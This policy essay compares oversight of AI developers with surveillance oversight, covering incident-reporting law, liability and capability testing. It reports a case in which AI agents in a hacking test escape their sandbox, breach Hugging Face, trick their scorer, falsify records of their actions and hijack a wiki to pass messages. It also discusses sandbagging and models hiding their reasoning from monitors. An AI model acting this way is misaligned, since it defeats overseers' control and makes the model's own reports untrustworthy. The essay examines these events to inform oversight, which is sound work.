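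Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, may test the limits further, although it concerns devices more than AI models. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, of telling candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews, according to Fortune (2026). Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's staff is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they took would be a problem. Proving use could be even harder in a dispute over AI models. Beck Reed Riden asks in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* how xAI could have shown that OpenAI used a stolen technique, even if the case had continued.

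Unvested equity, meaning shares that an employee has been promised but has not yet earned, is another reason to stay. Companies typically release these shares over about four years, and people who leave early give up the rest. This may do little to keep someone from joining a competitor, which can make up the loss with its own shares, but a government has no shares to offer. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers offer some researchers salaries that Nolan compares to those of professional athletes.

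Shares that someone has already earned cause a different problem. American federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have an exemption or waiver. A former OpenAI researcher who joins the government's testing centre may have to sell their OpenAI shares or stay away from OpenAI's models. If OpenAI restricts share sales, the researcher may be unable to test the models they know best.

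Some staff also promise not to criticise the firm they leave. DeepMind staff are protesting against a clause that forbids them to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Google says it will ease the terms for new hires. That would not in itself release people who have already signed. A researcher bound by the clause who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic could use much of what they know about DeepMind's safety work, but would take a risk by criticising it in public.

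### Whether rivals' knowledge reaches an overseer

Knowledge from inside the companies reaches overseers mostly as general expertise. Government testers have hired people from the companies, and former OpenAI staff have founded organisations that check developers. Beth Barnes started METR, and Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four levels of AI audit, set up the auditing institute AVERI.

Staff less often give specific evidence about a former employer. In April 2025, for example, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, was then working at Anthropic. OpenAI dropped that part of its restructuring plan the following month, but it had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the brief may have made little difference.

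Companies sometimes reveal directly what they know about each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models. Any regulator could read these results, but both companies had agreed to the tests, which did not cover unreleased models. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was copying its models, a practice that threatened OpenAI's business as well as American security.

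It is much harder to find a developer that learned from a recruit about a competitor's dangerous practice and told a regulator. Reporting it would draw attention to a possible breach of confidentiality by the company's own employee, and the competitor could respond by reporting whatever its own recruits knew. Overseers should not expect rivals to report each other's dangerous practices unless they have a commercial reason to.

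The recruit could make the report personally, but the law does little to encourage this. It is unclear how far SB 53 helps someone who has already left the company they are reporting, although the federal whistleblower bill would cover them. A regulator could also ask new arrivals at each developer, in confidence, how the developer's safeguards compare with those at their last job. No American AI law requires a regulator to do this.

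## Harms without an identifiable victim

Alarm oversight relies on victims to complain, but they do not always know that they have been harmed. The millions of victims of the telephone records programme found out only from a leak, after which some of them sued. When an AI system harms a particular person or company, the victim usually finds out about the harm but may not learn who was responsible.

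Diffuse risk is a chance of harm spread over so many people that nobody can show they in particular were wronged. A developer may expose everyone to a risk that could kill thousands of people but has not yet hurt anyone. A leak might reveal that the developer took this risk, but it could not identify any victims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The company's own monitoring detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of AI agents that had stolen credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police but did not know whose agents they were. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but these refused to process the hacking commands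 in the logs, so the staff used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level control of one cluster of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

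OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that installation offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

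OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. Credentials that OpenAI recovered from its agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) explains much more about why the agents attacked. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI initially thought the agents expected to find solutions at Hugging Face, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised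 that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so its exact figures deserve some caution. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but not of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

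Hugging Face did not seem eager to take action against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. A public interest law group brought the lawsuit that followed, Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

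The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on a new state law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this, although the company says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. The group may find it harder to show that it can sue at all, because the computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system claim for its losses, and the group itself was not hacked.

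### Ten expected deaths and no complaint

Suppose a developer runs a powerful model with weak safeguards for a month, creating a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths. A factory explosion that killed 10 people would bring investigators the same day and lawyers soon after. But in a country of 330 million people, the developer's decision adds only about 3 in 100 million to each person's risk of dying.

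When American agencies weigh the cost of a safety rule, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the developer has imposed a cost of $130 million on the public, but each person's share is about 40 cents. Filing a case in federal court costs $405, so even someone who knew all the figures would have no selfish reason to sue.

If a developer took a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, almost nobody would know, because 999 times out of 1,000 nothing happens. Journalists have no story, and customers have a product that works. The developer may even take its good luck as evidence that its safeguards were adequate. If developers took a hundred such risks, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent. An overseer who waited for complaints would therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of receiving none and never learning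 of the danger. By contrast, the farmers in McCubbins and Schwartz's account of fire-alarm oversight complain because a bad farm programme costs them money every year.

### When the law treats a risk as an injury

The US Supreme Court decided in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of harm that never materialises does not, by itself, entitle anyone to damages in a federal court. A car dealer had refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report from TransUnion, which had compared only names, flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question, but no business had seen the false alerts on the other 6,332.

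The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the others to the target of a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He also described a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she cannot sue for damages, even though she was in danger. A court would see most near misses by AI developers the same way.

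Kavanaugh accepted that a person can ask a court to prevent a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Someone who sues over a remote catastrophe therefore faces the same obstacle that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), as summarized by Midpage, an AI safety advocate asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures. The judge ruled that the advocate lacked standing, but let the advocate rewrite four of the five claims.

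Even in state courts, most negligence claims require an actual injury. Some states make an exception for people exposed to a toxic chemical, who can recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. There is no equivalent test for people put at risk by an AI developer's decisions.

Surveillance also causes diffuse harm. People who think the government may be watching can become more careful about what they say and read, whether or not anyone has collected their messages. In a 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers by PEN America, a writers' organisation, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic because of surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's disclosures. PEN's members are not typical of the public, and interest in terrorism rises and falls for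 other reasons, but when the public avoids difficult subjects, it suffers a loss that no single reader could sue over. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said army surveillance of civilians deterred them from political activity could not sue, because they had not shown a more specific injury.

The difference between surveillance and AI risk is one of degree. An unlawful surveillance programme has diffuse effects, but its files also record individual violations that an inspector general can find and count. A developer that risks a catastrophe may leave no individual violation to find.

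### Making a developer pay

If the catastrophe did happen, many people could sue, and the prospect of paying them should make a developer careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance narrows the gap only as far as insurers can pay, and after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning courts. California's SB 53 does not address the gap, since it imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI, according to the California Senate's press release.

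In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay earlier. He argues that some cases of modest harm reveal a risk of much greater harm that no company could compensate. In those cases, he says, courts should add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, in proportion to the larger risk. Courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding them, and Weil would drop that requirement.

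Suppose, using invented figures, that the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million and that the agents' escape also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage from that risk is $10 million. If no other lawsuit covered the same risk, OpenAI would owe about $15 million in total. It would pay while still solvent, and expecting to pay would give it a reason to contain its agents better.

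The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the jury preferred an expert who put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the punitive part would rise to $1 billion. Serious people disagree about AI risk by at least that much. But a court that ignores the larger risk in effect sets it at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than most experts would give.

Supreme Court precedents are also a problem for these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $1 billion award would be 200 times Hugging Face's loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's awards are based mostly on danger to such people. A legislature might do better to create a fine for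 near misses, payable to the state.

Weil's proposal also needs a victim willing to sue and a modest accident before the catastrophe. Some catastrophes might give no such warning. A more serious objection is that heavy damages for near misses give companies a reason to hide them. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. A company that expected to owe $1 billion in damages after disclosing its role might take much longer to do so, and an overseer trying to prevent a catastrophe probably needs the information more than the public needs the money.

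### Incident reporting

A law that requires developers to report incidents does not depend on complaints. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law, so a company's critics cannot use that law to obtain them.

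The state AI laws are weak in how they define an incident. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Goyal and colleagues concluded that California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but the institute says it is "far from clear" whether it did.

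The remaining category covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR's evidence of falsified transcripts seems to fit the first part, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the risk was materially higher. But the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one does not, the state may never learn that the decision was open to dispute.

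A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a larger gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test, so the bill would probably not have required a report. The bill's draft was dated 13 July, before the breach was public.

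Older laws can help when there is a known victim. As HSF Kramer explains, British and European data protection law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal data whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. That duty falls on the organisation that held the data, so it does not help when an AI system misbehaves without harming anyone.

### The European dispute over "serious incidents"

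The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss leads to none of these. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September, but it covered the Act's separate category of high-risk systems and not the duty on developers of general-purpose models.

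In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months, and that outside researchers discovered them. Nobody complained, because nobody was using the site. OpenAI confirmed the takeover on 5 September and filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW points out that neither deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without measurable harm.

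OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but had filed no formal report when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) appeared. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that its developer has not released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, argues that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're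 Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that developers may not have to report future ones.

The Hugging Face breach is an easier case than some because one of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. If only the unreleased research model had taken part, cep's reading would be harder to answer. That reading would also exempt the models that outsiders are least able to observe.

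In October, before the dispute was settled, the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does, the Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The inquiry is closer to patrol oversight, since the office can ask questions before anyone has shown that they were harmed.

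### Investigators and attorneys general

A report of an incident may not explain why it happened, so METR wants independent investigators to establish the causes, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done, and people outside the company would seldom have a reason to complain about that.

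A crash in 1974 showed why airlines need to share reports of near misses. That December, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such mistakes, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Waiving penalties would be harder to justify for an AI developer that had deliberately restarted a dangerous test to save time. It might suit the company's engineers better, since they often see a problem first and have less to gain from hiding it.

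Federal crash investigators also don't need an airline's invitation, but METR needed one from OpenAI and admits that this affected its work. Its investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they took this into account in decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One of them wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last, which would make it a more serious problem that the investigation took place on the company's terms.

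State attorneys general can sue without an invitation or an injured client, as the Florida Attorney General's suit against OpenAI shows, but they still have to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their published safety frameworks, so it depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, its agents had already taken over part of its research infrastructure but had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers. At that point, SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to file a report, and an attorney general would have had no reason to ask for one.

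## Judging capabilities instead of rights violations

An overseer who learned on 7 July 2026 that OpenAI was resuming its hacking tests would have had to work out what the AI agents might do next. Surveillance overseers seldom face this kind of question. When a Justice Department lawyer reviews an FBI agent's search of intercepted emails, the search is already over, and the lawyer decides whether it broke a rule. The lawyer may get this wrong, but the evidence is usually in the FBI's own records.

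Overseers cannot determine from records alone what an AI model could do, because that depends on how skilfully someone uses it and with what tools. Any harm also depends on who that person is and whether the developer's safeguards stop them.

### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

When the government uses Section 702 to watch foreigners abroad, it also collects their messages to and from Americans. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, covering about 3 per cent of targets in 2025. Its staff can search this data without a warrant, using an American's name, telephone number or email address.

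The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists three conditions for a search. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. Since Congress tightened the law in April 2024, an FBI supervisor or lawyer normally has to approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department reviews each one afterwards. A reviewer can read the agent's written reason for a single search and decide whether the facts supported it.

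The FBI's record was poor for several years. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), reviewers noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016 and blamed many on staff who fundamentally misunderstood the rule. A tool for running many searches at once multiplied the errors. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. FBI staff still went on to search for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

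About 9.4 per cent of the searches that the Justice Department reviewed failed the three conditions in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022 and less than 1 per cent in the year from 20 April 2024. The FBI had made several changes by then. Its software used to include Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched the data by accident. From 2021 they had to opt in. Staff also used to pick a justification from a menu. After the court questioned this, the FBI made them write one in their own words, and since September 2023 they have had to do so before running the search.

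The table shows what the Justice Department's reviewers found after the 2024 law took effect.

| Searches reviewed | Number | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| All those the FBI labelled as concerning Americans, 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025 | About 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) |
| Random sample of those labelled as concerning foreigners, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Those labelled as concerning foreigners at 18 field offices and one headquarters division, up to January 2025 | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) |

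Of the 127 improper searches for Americans, 59 broke only a procedural rule, usually because the agent had skipped an approval. The other 68 failed the three conditions, but 37 contained typing errors and 13 lacked filters to narrow the results. In the remaining 18, or about one search in 500, the agent did not have enough facts to justify the search.

The number of searches has fallen too. The FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives 57,094 for the year to November 2023, 5,518 the next year and 7,413 the year after. Part of the fall since 2021 comes from a change in method, because the FBI now counts each search term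 once, however often its staff use it.

The inspector general did not re-examine individual searches and relied on the Justice Department's own legal judgements. More seriously, reviewers could check only the searches the FBI had logged. In August 2024 the department learned of a filter in the FBI's system that let agents pick a person from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so, according to Just Security, it kept no count of these searches and probably sought no approval for them. The department told the surveillance court that it had no historical data for checking them, and the FBI did not disable the filter until early 2025. In much the same way, the NSA had not applied the court's rules to its alert list.

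Other official compliance rates are close to the inspector general's. In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), staff put compliance at 98.5 per cent for April to November 2024, and ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts it at 98.9 per cent. Neither rate can include unlogged searches.

In March 2026 the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, according to government talking points described in The American Prospect (2026). The ruling is still secret, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release on 24 November. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection would continue because the court authorises it a year at a time, so the programme now depends on the secret ruling.

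### Whether a lawful programme is justified

A search can meet every legal condition and still be a bad idea. Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil rights officer at the Department of Homeland Security, developed this criticism in a 2015 article, *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*. By "intelligence legalism" she meant a system that turns limits on surveillance into legal rules, has a court enforce some of them and gives lawyers much of the power inside the agencies. She accepted that it had made the NSA take compliance seriously. But the law protects only some of what people value about privacy. Once lawyers have said that a programme is legal, there may be nobody whose job is to ask whether its benefits are worth the intrusion. A good compliance record can also make a programme look more legitimate, which makes it harder to reform.

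The telephone records programme fits this account well. The surveillance court was policing analysts' searches in 2009, five years before the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on whether the programme had been useful.

The FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern politicians, journalists, religious organisations and the like, raise a similar question. The Board's staff count 839 of them in 2025, up from 227 in 2024. Reviewers found no sensitive search that failed the three conditions in the year after the 2024 law. Even if all 839 met those conditions, that would not show that the FBI should run nearly four times as many of these searches.

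Some overseers do ask about the value of surveillance. The Board's staff note that 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. That shows how much officials use the data, but not what they would have missed without it. Strict checking may also deter staff from running searches they should run. Several officials told the inspector general they were worried that this had happened at the FBI. A compliance rate would not reveal the problem, because it covers only the searches that staff ran.

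Schlanger's argument makes it easy to forget that overseers can tell whether an agency broke a legal rule more easily than whether a programme is worthwhile. Judge Walton could establish that the NSA had broken the court's rules, but he had little means of disputing the government's claim that the programme was vital. AI overseers have to assess claims like the government's much more often.

### What counts as a dangerous model

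SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, is only part of its definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident to which a frontier model contributes materially in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
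- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes risks from information that anyone can already find elsewhere. An overseer who applies it has to estimate how much the model adds to what a criminal could do without it, and how likely the criminal is to get past the safeguards.

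Developers try to make the estimate more manageable by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice (someone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

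The word "meaningful" leaves a lot to judgement. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Acting on such a possibility is reasonable for a dangerous capability, since proof may come only from an attack. By contrast, no reviewer would report an FBI agent merely because a search might have been improper. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to rely on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as on observed harms.

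Competition can weaken capability thresholds. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company may feel pressure to release a model that has crossed a threshold if its competitors might release similar models anyway. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

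### How testers estimate a capability

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network without human help. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the real attack. They cannot attack a working hospital, so they build a practice network with known weaknesses and hide a file in it.
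2. They choose a version of the model. The public version may refuse to hack anything, so they often test one with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.
3. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They write instructions, supply hacking tools, and decide how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets. Sometimes they also train it on similar tasks.
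4. A program checks whether the model retrieved the file. People, or other models, read the transcripts for near misses and cheating.
5. The testers compare the result with what people can do without the model, and then with the threshold.
6. If the model has crossed the threshold or come close, testers attack its safeguards to find out whether they would stop a determined user.

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, as long as the model did not cheat, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better elicitation might have led it to pass. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts and tools. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Researchers keep finding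 such methods, so a model that fails a test in March may pass it in September even if its developer has not changed it.

Ordinary mistakes can hide a model's ability too. A fault in the test may make a task impossible, as it did for many of the tasks that OpenAI gave its agents before the break-in. Testers may also run short of time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days.

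A model might also perform below its real ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers had hidden the ability in a simple way and had good examples. Testers may struggle to get expert examples of a dangerous task.

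Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can look there for signs that a model has noticed the test. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Finding no such signs in the reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did not notice the test.

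### A thousand clean searches and a thousand failures

Suppose a reviewer draws 1,000 FBI searches at random from a complete log and finds no violations. If 0.3 per cent of all searches broke the rules, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean ones would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In a year with 7,413 searches, that would mean at most about 22 improper ones.

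The calculation works because every search in the log was equally likely to be selected, so the sample represents the rest. The sample cannot cover searches outside the log, such as those FBI staff made with the filter. In the Justice Department's real sample, 4 of 498 searches broke a rule. If the department drew them purely at random, a similar calculation puts the true rate of violations between 0.2 and 2 per cent.

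If a model fails at a hacking task 1,000 times in a row, the same arithmetic puts its success rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only for attempts with the same instructions, tools and time limit. The testers have learned only what they managed to elicit, because their attempts are not a random sample of everything attackers might try. Nobody can draw such a sample, because no list of future attacks exists.

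A success rate of 0.3 per cent would not be very reassuring in any case, because a model that succeeds that often has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. One success may be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts and recognise when one has worked. By contrast, an agency that broke the rules in 0.3 per cent of its searches would still have a fairly good record.

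Testers can make a failure more informative by hiring skilled attackers and varying their methods. They can also test easier parts of a dangerous task, because a model that cannot do those is unlikely to complete the whole task. This works well for weak models, but once a model can do the easy parts, the developer can no longer argue that it is too incapable to be dangerous and has to show that its safeguards work. Gomez and colleagues note that safeguards also fail sometimes, and that attackers' methods improve.

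### The trial of 153 novices

Researchers can measure a model's effect on people more directly by giving it to some of them and not to others. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. They reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

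About four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists. Before it, much of the concern rested on written tests, which do not measure whether someone can do the work by hand. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, its figures are consistent with AI help raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, nearly doubling it.

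It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. Developers had already released newer models when the results appeared. A regulator could still use the trial as a reference point by giving a new model the same quick written tests that the mid-2025 models took. Similar scores would suggest that the finding still holds, while much higher scores would be a reason to run a new trial. The inspector general's figures for 2024 and 2025 are also ageing, but they describe what the FBI did in that period and will not change unless someone finds more unlogged searches.

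### Duties that an overseer can audit

AI laws also regulate what companies do, and an overseer can check much of this the way the Justice Department checks searches. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework to run a hacking evaluation before every release, an auditor with access to its records can find out whether it ran one, when, and who approved the release. An overseer can check deadlines for incident reports just as easily.

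Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model's behaviour with audits of a company's technical systems and of its decision-making. Audits of the model cost the most, and their findings go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. It costs less to establish who can approve a release or override a safety decision, and those findings stay valid for longer. The EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

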